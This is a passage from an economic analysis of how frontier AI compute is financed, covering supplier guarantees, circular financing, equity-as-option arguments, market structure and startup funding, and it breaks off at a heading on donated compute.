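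A Bank of America analyst put Broadcom's maximum exposure from such guarantees at $370 billion, but its largest loss in an extreme stress test at only $42 billion. The loss is smaller because Broadcom pays only what a sale of the chips does not cover. In the October deal, it would pay any amount by which the chips' sale price fell short of 72.5% of the rent still owed. If Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion of rent outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe about $16 billion. If they sold for $40 billion, it would owe nothing. But Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI has collapsed, and few buyers would want the chips then.

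If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would have to pay on its guarantees, its convertible notes would lose much of their value, and it would lose a major customer for its AI chips. KSL reported that Broadcom expects $115 billion of revenue from these chips in its 2027 financial year, when Anthropic is likely to be its largest customer for them. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co called the arrangement "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies. Some defaults by Anthropic could make much of its rent due immediately while limiting its use of the notes to pay it.

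### Circular and opaque financing

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that the growth of this financing links parts of the financial system, making trouble in one area more likely to spread to others.

Broadcom's notes are an example of circular financing, because Broadcom lends Anthropic part of the money to lease chips that Broadcom sells. The sales are real, since Anthropic gets the chips and can earn money with them. But the money that repays the notes, or gives the shares their value, must eventually come from Anthropic's customers. If that money doesn't arrive, Broadcom will have recorded sales and borne part of their cost itself.

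The arrangements are also hard for outsiders to follow. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the first chip deal from the filings of four other companies. It found another deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release from the cloud company CoreWeave but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. Lenders can't easily judge what a supplier's guarantee is worth if they can't see what else the supplier has promised.

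AI borrowing is already large relative to the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Those companies' debts and other commitments, including those off their balance sheets, exceed $4 trillion. The industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

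In its *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025), the Bank of England expected AI infrastructure to cost more than $5 trillion over five years. About half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt, which averages roughly $500 billion of outside money a year. According to 董, AI-related financing worldwide had passed $455 billion by late October 2026. The two figures may not cover the same deals, but outside financing has started at about the average pace implied by the Bank's forecast.

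The Bank's warning is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, because Epoch AI asked whether developers can raise the money now, while the Bank is concerned with what happens if investors change their minds. The Bank of England found that market swings in the second half of 2026 had so far spread little and that the British financial system had been resilient. Anthropic completed its record share sale in the same week in November that companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value.

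Even so, circular financing makes a sudden stop in funding more likely. A fall in expected AI revenue would make lenders doubt that Anthropic can repay them, lower the resale value of its chips, and weaken the companies that guarantee its debts. The chips and the guarantees look like separate protections in the contracts, but both depend on demand for AI.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

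Even willing investors cannot keep compute spending growing at its recent pace for long, because the money has to come out of the world's savings. The largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI is nearly $700 billion in 2026, or about 0.6% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. AI spending would then reach 5% of the world economy in about two years if it tripled every year, a little over three years if it doubled, and six years if it grew by half.

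The world saves about a quarter of what it produces, so AI spending equal to 5% of world output would absorb a fifth of all savings. The rest would have to fund housing, factories and government deficits. The 5% limit isn't fixed, but changing it makes little difference to when spending would reach it. If spending doubles each year, it would reach 10% only about a year after reaching 5%.

The bond market could come under pressure sooner. If the largest cloud companies doubled their AI-related bond issues two more times while other companies issued as much as before, these bonds would make up about a quarter of the market for highly rated corporate debt. Many funds limit how much they hold in one company or industry, so borrowers would have to pay higher interest to attract new buyers.

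Financing therefore tends to get more expensive before it runs out. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may already be helping to push up real (after-inflation) interest rates around the world. A developer with high margins can pay more, but higher rates would first rule out projects with thin margins or distant revenue.

AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. But even if the economy grew 20% a year, the top of Amodei's range, spending that doubled every year would reach 5% of the world economy in a little over four years, only about a year later than at 5% growth. Developers would also have to pay for the chips before the extra growth appeared. So Epoch AI is probably right about the next year or two, but its argument doesn't justify expecting the same growth in spending throughout the 2030s.

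### Equity as an option on a very large market

Shareholders may pay for a developer that looks too expensive on its likely sales, because they gain so much if it does far better than expected. *Frontier AI Labs*, an essay from mid-2025 in the newsletter East Wind, compares such shares to a call option, which gives its owner the right, but no obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. The argument has five steps:

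1. Sales of subscriptions and access to models do not justify the price of the shares.
2. AI may open up a far larger market, mainly by doing work that people now do for wages.
3. A frontier developer would capture a substantial part of that market.
4. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, while their possible gain is many times larger.
5. The shares can therefore be worth buying even if the developer will probably disappoint.

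For the first step, the essay estimates that subscriptions could add about $1 trillion to the value of AI companies in an optimistic case. The leading private ones were already worth nearly $500 billion at the time. It expects sales of model access to level off at tens of billions of dollars a year because prices fall so quickly. That forecast now looks too low, since Anthropic alone has revenue of $68 billion a year, mostly from businesses. The essay values companies at ten times their revenue, which would make Anthropic worth about $680 billion, but investors accepted a valuation of $1.5 trillion in November. Fast growth justifies a higher multiple, so only some of the difference comes from investors betting that AI will transform the economy.

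The second and third steps rest on a rough calculation. The essay counts $8 trillion of wages in Western service industries that AI could affect, and assumes that AI replaces 20% of the jobs and that AI companies collect 20% of what employers save. This gives $320 billion of revenue a year. AI that could do nearly all such work would bring in several times as much, and robots would add revenue from physical work. The weakest number is the share that AI companies collect, because competition may leave most of the savings with their customers.

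The fourth step also explains why lenders want guarantees and shareholders do not. Suppose a developer owes $50 billion and faces two equally likely outcomes. The company is worth $70 billion on average in both rows of the table.

| Company's eventual value, US$ billions | Shareholders get, on average | Lenders get, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 120 | 35 | 35 |
| 0 or 140 | 45 | 25 |

In the second row, the company's future is more uncertain but no better on average. Shareholders gain $10 billion because they keep everything above the debt in the good outcome, and their shares can't fall below zero in the bad one. Lenders lose the same $10 billion because they never receive more than $50 billion, however well the company does. An investor who believes that AI will either transform the economy or disappoint badly should therefore prefer shares to unsupported loans.

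An option can be worth its price even when the most likely outcome is a loss. A $10 billion stake with a 90% chance of becoming worthless and a 10% chance of being worth $200 billion is worth $20 billion on average. Early investors in Anthropic have done very well on a bet of this kind. The company's value rose about 24-fold, from $61.5 billion when the essay appeared to $1.5 trillion at its listing, although each investor's gain was smaller because the company had issued new shares in between. One developer's success does not show that the price was right given what investors knew at the time.

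The comparison with an option fails in several ways. The buyer of an ordinary option pays once and knows exactly what it will deliver. A frontier developer has to keep raising money for larger models, and existing shareholders who do not contribute end up owning a smaller share of the company. Shareholders also have no contract entitling them to part of the future market, and established companies such as Google are better placed to win that market, according to the essay itself.

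Traders price an ordinary option using the price of the underlying asset and how much it moves, but a market that does not exist yet has no price to observe. To justify the $820 billion of Anthropic's value above ten times its revenue, an investor could assume a 5% chance that the company becomes worth another $16 trillion, or a 1% chance of another $82 trillion. Investors have no evidence that would let them distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, so they can use the option argument to justify almost any share price.

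Unlike the owner of an option, who can let it expire at no further cost, a developer still owes money for the compute it has ordered. Anthropic would owe much of its roughly $900 billion of commitments even if the large market never appeared. Its shareholders could lose no more than they had paid for their shares, so the remaining losses would fall on its lenders and suppliers, including Broadcom and Google.

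## What rivalry and existing businesses add to spending

Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on investors, lenders and suppliers. Google and Meta can also spend their advertising profits, and Amazon and Microsoft can spend their profits from cloud computing and software. These four may have good reason to spend more on AI than sales of their models would justify, because a good model can help their other businesses. Such benefits belong in G, the gains other than sales, in the formula for willingness to pay.

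Competition between developers can also raise spending, but the usual spending rule leaves it out. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), for example, derives the most profitable training budget for a monopolist and acknowledges that competing firms might choose differently.

### Gains beyond model sales

A developer may spend money to keep rivals from taking its market. Suppose it would earn $10 billion as the only supplier, but it and a rival would earn $3 billion each if they shared the market. The rival would pay up to $3 billion to enter, but the developer would pay up to $7 billion to keep it out, because competition lowers their combined profit. A sole supplier's profit could be very large. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a monopolist that charges businesses one fee for access to AI and another for using it. The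 monopolist typically raises the usage fee to the highest level at which businesses will still choose AI over workers.

This motive is weaker when a developer has several strong rivals. If it drives out one of four competitors, it pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the other three. The motive also depends on spending keeping newcomers out, and so far it hasn't. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and that 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a widely used ranking.

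Protecting an existing business is a separate motive, and a stronger one for Google and Microsoft. People who use a rival's AI assistant may stop using Google's search engine or Microsoft's office software. If a business earns $100 billion a year, and owning a frontier model lowers the chance of losing $20 billion of that from 30% to 10%, the model is worth $4 billion a year even if nobody pays to use it.

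But a company can often protect its business with someone else's model, as Apple has done by building on Google's technology. If a licensed model would lower the chance of loss to 12%, owning one is worth only $0.4 billion a year more than licensing. Ownership is worth more if the supplier might raise its price or keep its best models for itself. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists selective access to the most capable models as a risk to competition.

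Meta's main business also explains why it gave away its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not reduce its main source of revenue and helped people who make content for its platforms. They also thought that Meta, having started late, could matter in the market only by releasing its models openly.

An existing business can also discourage spending. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm (recounted in Sheldon 2008, *The Biotechnology Sector*). A Google chatbot, for example, takes some users from Google's search engine. But once a rival offers an equally good chatbot, Google will lose those users anyway, so it has little reason to hold back.

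Cloud companies also buy chips to rent them out. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models and capacity for other companies' work. Google also supplies and invests in Anthropic, so it gains even when customers prefer Anthropic's models to its own.

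Being able to rent out spare chips makes a large order much less risky. If a company could rent out each unused dollar of compute for 80 cents, the newsvendor rule would require only a 9% chance of using it, instead of 33%. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar argument on a July 2024 earnings call, saying that under-investing was a far greater risk than over-investing, partly because Alphabet could put the infrastructure to other uses. But demand for rented AI chips would probably fall at the same time as demand for Google's own models, which weakens this argument.

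Finally, a developer can use its models internally. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best internal models makes faster progress on the next one. A company can buy cheaper programming from a rival, so the gain comes from having a model that others lack. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research, and its unreleased model makes that research 10% more productive than the best model on the market would. The unreleased model would be worth about $2 billion a year, or only $1 billion in total if rivals caught up after six months.

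### Why a larger market may not bring in more firms

A company's gain from a frontier model depends on how many rivals it has. The economist John Sutton developed the leading theory of how spending and the number of firms determine each other. It concerns sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Sunk costs are exogenous if technology fixes them, like the price of the smallest efficient factory, and endogenous if firms choose them, like advertising and research.

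Sheldon works through the exogenous case. N identical firms each pay F to enter a market in which buyers spend a total of S. Each firm then decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Before the entry cost, each earns:

Profit per firm = S ÷ N²

Each of the N firms gets an equal share of sales, S ÷ N, and earns a profit margin of 1 ÷ N, so its profit is S ÷ N². Firms enter until that profit only just covers F, so N is the square root of S ÷ F. A market four times as large therefore has room for twice as many firms.

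The result is very different when buyers follow quality and firms can improve quality by spending more. A larger market makes a better product more profitable, so the existing firms spend more on quality, and a newcomer has to match them. To see this in a simple version of the theory, suppose that buyers choose the product with the most quality per dollar and that 1% more quality costs β% more. F is now the amount each firm chooses to spend. A firm stops raising quality when the cost of a little more equals the extra profit from it:

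β × F = 2 × S × (N − 1)² ÷ N³

For a given number of firms, spending per firm and profit before that spending (S ÷ N²) both rise in proportion to the market, so market growth does not allow more firms to enter. The table compares the two cases, assuming an entry cost of $15 billion a year in the first and a β of 4 in the second.

| Market, US$ billions a year | Firms if the cost is fixed | Spending per firm, US$ billions | Firms if buyers follow quality | Spending per firm, US$ billions |
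|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 800 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 59 |
| 3,200 | 14 | 15 | 3 | 237 |

The $200 billion market is about the size of the generative AI market in August 2026, and $15 billion is about what OpenAI spent on research in 2025. The value of β is an assumption, and a higher value would allow more firms. If quality rose with the logarithm of spending, as test scores roughly do, each further improvement would cost more and the number of firms would grow slowly. With a threshold of $1 billion, the largest market in the table would have room for four firms instead of three.

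Studies of other industries, including Sutton's of twenty food and drink markets in six countries, mostly support the theory. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found that market growth lowers the minimum level of concentration faster where sunk costs are exogenous. *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?* (Ellickson) identified 51 regional supermarket markets in the United States, and in each of them four to six firms made most of the sales, whatever the market's size. Larger markets had more firms, but the additional ones were small and low-quality. *Supermarkets as a Natural Oligopoly*, also by Ellickson, found that quality rose with market size.

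AI looks similar in some ways. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while a few firms continued to dominate the market. But the number of developers offering the best model available at some price rose from two to eight over about three years, which we would not expect from Sutton's theory. This count includes cheap models that are the best at their price, so it may overstate how many firms compete at the top.

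The theory also depends on how much of the market a firm can win by outspending the others. In his 1998 book, Sutton measured this with an "escalation parameter", which, according to a review by Vahaly, compares a new entrant's profitability with what existing firms spend on research. The parameter should be high for AI because one general model can serve many industries, which Korinek and Vipra call economies of scope. But it would be lower if customers preferred different models for different jobs or were content with a cheap one. Sutton's theory therefore fits programming, where customers pay for models near the frontier, better than it fits translation.

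### Races for a single prize

In a patent race, only the first firm to succeed gets the prize. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two firms would each spend $25 billion, or $50 billion together, and four would each spend $18.75 billion, or $75 billion together. Spending would be higher if the highest spender always won. Two firms would then spend $100 billion together on average, and half the time their combined spending would exceed the value of the prize.

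Rivals may also try harder when they all follow the same approach. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) showed that, under certain conditions, firms put more effort into research as the uncertainties they face become more correlated. One reason is that a firm can't count on winning by luck if its rivals are likely to succeed at the same time, so it has to move faster. This part of the theory fits AI well because the leading developers train similar models on similar chips.

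The assumption of a single prize fits less well, because several developers earn large revenues at the same time and the leading model often changes within months. No patent prevents a rival from building an equally good one. Sutton's theory therefore describes the market better so far. A race would describe it better if the first developer to reach some capability gained a lasting lead, which the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe could produce.

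Even a small chance of such a prize could justify very large budgets. If five companies each saw a 10% chance that a $10 trillion prize existed, and each company's chance of winning it equalled its share of their total spending, each would spend $160 billion. If they thought the chance was 1%, each would spend $16 billion. Companies, like investors who treat shares as options, can't tell such small probabilities apart, so their spending may depend heavily on what their executives believe.

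Amodei and his interviewer, Patel, disagreed about how far a developer should match its rivals' spending. Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more gains than buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there was some gain, but again pointed to the risk of bankruptcy. Google could survive a mistake that would bankrupt Anthropic, so rivalry should raise Google's budget more than Anthropic's.

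### The case for three or four firms

Amodei forecasts three or four main AI firms because entry is expensive, as it is in cloud computing, where a few firms make moderate profits. He told Patel that monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. AI models have much weaker network effects. He expects AI developers to differ from one another more than cloud companies do, because their models have different styles and are good at different kinds of work, even within programming.

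The Cournot formula can be applied to his example of a newcomer with $100 billion. In a $200 billion market, three firms would each earn $22.2 billion a year before development costs. If a fourth entered, each would earn $12.5 billion. The newcomer would need eight years to earn back its $100 billion, compared with four and a half at the profits the three firms earned before it entered. Together, the four would earn $16.7 billion a year less than the three did. This estimate probably overstates the newcomer's profits, because the formula gives it an equal share of sales immediately.

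Competition looked much harsher in November 2024. Korinek and Vipra reported that 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's in only about 55% of comparisons. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra judged this to be close to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut one another until price equals the cost of supply. If products are identical and firms have sunk costs, such a market can support only one firm, because if a second entered, neither could recover its investment.

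The gross margins of Anthropic and OpenAI show that prices have since stayed well above the cost of running the models. This supports Amodei's view that profits need not fall to zero, although it doesn't show that they will cover development costs. Anthropic was also short of compute, and a firm that cannot serve more customers has little reason to cut prices.

Patel's main objection was that rivals could copy one another too quickly for profits to last. He argued that new methods for building AI spread faster than almost any other technology, and that AI research depends on raw intelligence, which advanced AI would make abundant. If every company could use AI to build an equally good model, competition would come much closer to the Bertrand case. Amodei agreed that AI might one day be able to build models for anyone. But he thought this would make every industry easy to enter, not just AI,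 and would happen long after AI matched the best human experts.

Amodei's answer concerns the distant future, but imitation can reduce profits much sooner. It can also reduce spending, because fewer companies will pay for research that others can soon use. In the present market, imitation seems fast enough to shorten each model's commercial life but too slow to remove the leaders' margins.

Even without imitation, the number of firms the market can support may not stay at three or four. Korinek and Vipra noted that rising development costs reduce this number, while better models increase it by making the market larger. They could not tell whether costs or market size would grow faster. In the Cournot formula, the number of firms stays the same if both triple. In the first eight months of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than their compute spending had been growing,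 so the market may recently have gained some room for more firms. If revenue growth slows before spending growth does, one of the leaders may have to leave the market.

### What the large technology companies spend

The largest technology companies have increased their spending faster than analysts expected. The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion by the five largest American technology firms in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Four companies alone now plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

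Only a small part of this money goes into training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 Google DeepMind used computing power equivalent to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of roughly 4 million that Google had in operation. It estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, used about 1.0 million, compared with the 2.3 million that Meta owned. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The table applies that split to Alphabet and Meta and assumes that, as at OpenAI, final training runs use one-tenth of research compute.

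| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending in 2026, US$ billions | up to 205 | up to 145 |
| Frontier laboratory's share of AI compute | 40% | 43% |
| Share for frontier research and training | 20% | 22% |
| Equivalent capital spending, US$ billions | 41 | 31 |
| Of which for final training runs, US$ billions | 4 | 3 |

These rough estimates assume that all capital spending goes to AI and that the companies use up the equipment in one year. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million chips, so frontier research and training could account for about an eighth to a third of Alphabet's AI compute. Meta's share may have risen since it made frontier AI a priority in late 2025, when it promised its laboratory industry-leading computing power and offered researchers very high pay.

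Much of Meta's remaining compute runs the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. These are also large neural networks, so Meta can move some chips between them and its other AI work. This gives it a use for spare chips even though, unlike Google, it has no large cloud business. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

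Amazon and Microsoft earn more from supplying AI developers, so their capital spending is an even worse guide to what they would pay for their own models. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana supplied Anthropic with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, nearly half of all the compute Anthropic used. Both companies also develop models, and Epoch AI thinks those efforts may already have a lot of compute.

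Some companies can no longer cover this spending from the cash their businesses generate. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, so a company that generated $180 billion and spent $205 billion on data centres would have to find $25 billion from savings or lenders. It could still report a healthy profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If that were five years, only $41 billion would count against the first year's profit.

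Negative free cash flow weakens these companies' main financial advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. While advertising profits covered the cost, Alphabet and Meta could increase their spending without outside funding. Further increases will depend more on lenders, unless the companies' income rises as fast as their spending. Negative free cash flow doesn't show that the investment is a mistake, since even profitable data centres must be paid for before they earn anything.

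They may also find it hard to cut back. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle, they have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI.

### The Colossus lease

Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and operating as SpaceXAI, built compute faster than it found customers. By the end of 2025, it had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, mostly in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had been using.

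Grok-2's early success had made it look as if anyone with enough money could train a frontier model. SpaceXAI's lease of its older site suggests that money makes it easier to train a competitive model than to attract customers, since the company would probably have kept the chips if it had needed them to serve users of its own models. But SpaceXAI has not given up on frontier AI. It plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, so it may also have leased out the older site because it expected to have newer chips.

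Anthropic had ordered too little compute and was probably willing to pay a high price. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the top of the range that Denain and Wu used for ordinary rentals. The true price is lower because the $15 billion also covers capacity in Colossus 2. If Anthropic got as much capacity there as in Colossus 1, it would pay about $2.85 an hour. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

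SpaceX also helped a direct competitor, Anthropic, serve more customers by leasing it the chips. SpaceX evidently valued the rent more than any advantage from leaving Anthropic short of compute, and it has since rented capacity to Google as well. But it could recover its costs this way only because other developers had underestimated demand. If they had all built too much at once, SpaceX would have struggled to rent out the chips for anything close to what they had cost.

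## What startups, followers and non-profits can spend

Most organisations that want to train a frontier model have neither Google's profits nor Anthropic's sales. They can raise money from investors who expect them to succeed, train a cheaper model behind the frontier, build a model for one kind of work, or find someone to donate the computing. These routes bring in from a few million to a few billion dollars. By comparison, Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, or about $108 million a day.

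### Raising money on expectations

In 2025, four young AI companies each raised about $2 billion in a single round. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had not released a product when they raised the money. Reflection AI wanted to build open-weight frontier models in the United States. Only Mistral, a French company, already sold its own models to many businesses.

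The table compares these rounds with Anthropic's last private round, its Series H. Anthropic raised $65 billion in that round from sovereign wealth funds, asset managers and other investors, when its annualised revenue had just passed $47 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*.

| Company | Date | Raised, US$ billions | Valuation, US$ billions | Approximate share sold |
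|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | 2.0 | 32 | 6% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | 2.0 | 12 | 17% |
| Mistral | September 2025 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 15% |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | 2.0 | 8 | 25% |
| Anthropic | 2026 | 65.0 | 965 | 7% |

Each of the $2 billion rounds would have covered less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic sold about the same share of itself as Safe Superintelligence did and raised more than 30 times as much money. A startup valued at $32 billion could not raise $65 billion, because that is about twice what the whole company is worth. Investors will back a company with no sales, but they will put in far more if it has revenue.

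A startup can also spend only a small part of the money it raises on a model. Suppose a startup wants $2 billion to last three years and spends a quarter of it on staff, roughly in line with the ratio of staff costs to R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. That leaves $500 million a year for compute. If final training runs take 10% to 23% of that, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the startup can spend $50 million to $115 million a year on them. OpenAI paid about as much for GPT-4, released in 2023.

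Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the gap is smaller than it looks. He argued that the larger companies spend much of their money on inference, engineers and sales staff, so Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion of total funding compared better with what they had left for research. This was fair at the time, since Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and $3 billion would have covered about nine months of that.

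The argument is weaker now. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Its research compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, and Safe Superintelligence's entire funding would have covered at most four months of that. A company that thinks it has a better method than scaling may not need to spend as much, but it will have to raise far more if its method works only in very large training runs.

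### Following at lower cost

A follower, which trains behind the frontier, can avoid many of the leaders' expenses because it knows which ideas worked and can use distillation to learn from the answers of the leaders' models. Martens (2025), writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes how developers do this with chain-of-thought data, in which questions are paired with the logical steps to the right answers so that small models learn more efficiently. Martens also argues that large models had run into diminishing returns to scale by mid-2024, and that developers were moving from costly initial training to cheaper fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did make it cheaper to follow, but the leaders then increased their own spending several times over.

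DeepSeek, a Chinese developer financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the best-known figure for cheap training. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model gave a training cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A draft study, *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, puts the total for V3 and its updates up to V3.2 at about 3 million chip-hours and $12 million. Nearly all of the difference in cost comes from the draft's higher assumed rental price of about $4 an hour.

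DeepSeek said in its report that its $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run made up the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, all the computing behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. The $5.6 million also leaves out staff. Because it is based on a rental price, it covers 2,048 chips for only the roughly two months of the run, while DeepSeek needed chips all year for its other work. V3 was very cheap even after a tenfold correction, but the correction matters more to a newcomer, which could easily mistake $5.6 million for the full cost of entering the field.

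The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai are a better test because they cover whole companies. Denain and Wu found that Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, and that MiniMax spent about $140 million over a similar period. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only about $30 million on the final training runs of all the models they released in a year.

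If followers save money by skipping experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than they do at the frontier. Denain and Wu tested this prediction, and MiniMax fits it. Final runs took 23% of its R&D compute, compared with 10% of OpenAI's. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would have been a cheap way to get training data. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's Opus models, the exchanges would have cost about $650,000 in total.

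Z.ai does not fit the prediction, since its share was only 12%. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, possibly because Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers, but the model could also have learned this from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. The shares also measure money rather than computing work, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs.

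These shares give a rough estimate of how much a follower could save on a larger project. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024. A follower with MiniMax's ratio of final runs to R&D compute would need $2.2 billion of R&D compute to support the same runs, less than half of OpenAI's total. With Z.ai's ratio, it would need $4.1 billion. Most of the difference between OpenAI's budget and those of MiniMax and Z.ai therefore comes from training much smaller models, and only some from skipping experiments.

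Followers have still done well with small budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of cybersecurity skills in October 2026, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Z.ai's published accounts end more than a year earlier, and it has raised more money since, so staying that close may now take more than $216 million a year.

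A follower can expect to reach a fixed level of training compute fairly soon, but not to catch the leaders. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that, among notable models released since 2010, only three in a typical year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The number of models above any fixed level grows much faster. The first known model to use more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, when 10²⁶ operations would be far behind the frontier.

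### Whether followers' revenue could pay for a frontier attempt

MiniMax and Z.ai depended on investors even for the models they had. The table builds on Epoch AI's breakdown of their spending and Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue as a share of total expenses | 46% | 17% | 9% |
| Revenue left after inference, US$ millions | 1,800 | 15 | 18 |
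| Share of R&D compute this would cover | 44% | 11% | 10% |

Neither Chinese company could have come close to funding a frontier attempt from its sales. In the cheapest case above, a follower needs $2.2 billion of R&D compute to match OpenAI's 2024 training runs. MiniMax kept 28 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, so it would need about $7.8 billion of revenue a year, 110 times what it was earning. Z.ai kept 67 cents and would need about 60 times its revenue. These multiples exclude staff costs, and OpenAI's 2024 budget is already small by 2026 standards.

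Z.ai and MiniMax each raised roughly $600 million by listing their shares in January 2026. Z.ai was spending $570 million a year more than it earned, so the money would have lasted about a year at that rate. MiniMax's shortfall was about $350 million a year, so its money would have lasted less than two years. Unless their sales grow very quickly, how long these companies can keep following depends on investors.

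Low prices make that harder, because a follower can't charge as much as the leaders for a model that is several months behind, especially if other companies can host it too. Following the leaders therefore reduces a model's revenue as well as its cost.

### Models for one kind of work

A startup can avoid this competition by building a model for a single task. Developing a model costs between about $10,000 in compute for adapting an existing one and about $10 million for training one from scratch, according to the draft paper *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*. The draft estimates that the Chinese company Tencent, for instance, spent less than $1 million, and probably less than $100,000, to train a small translation model on 1.2 trillion tokens. It rates the model as equal to or better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro at translation.

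Other specialists start from a model that someone else has paid for. The social media company Weibo built VibeThinker on a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. VibeThinker has only 1.5 billion parameters, but it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on selected mathematics and coding tests. Pinterest trained its own system for matching images with text, which works better on Pinterest's material than general alternatives.

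These results are narrower than they seem, because a developer can train a small model to do well on a few tests without making it useful for anything else. But a company that needs only translation has no reason to pay for a frontier model. In the entry model described earlier, a specialist faces a much lower threshold, C₀, and a smaller market, so it can make a good profit and still have no reason to spend $1 billion.

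So specialising is usually an alternative to training a frontier model rather than a step towards one. A task with a very large market, such as programming, would be the exception, but the leading developers already spend heavily there and customers want the best general models.

### Donated compute

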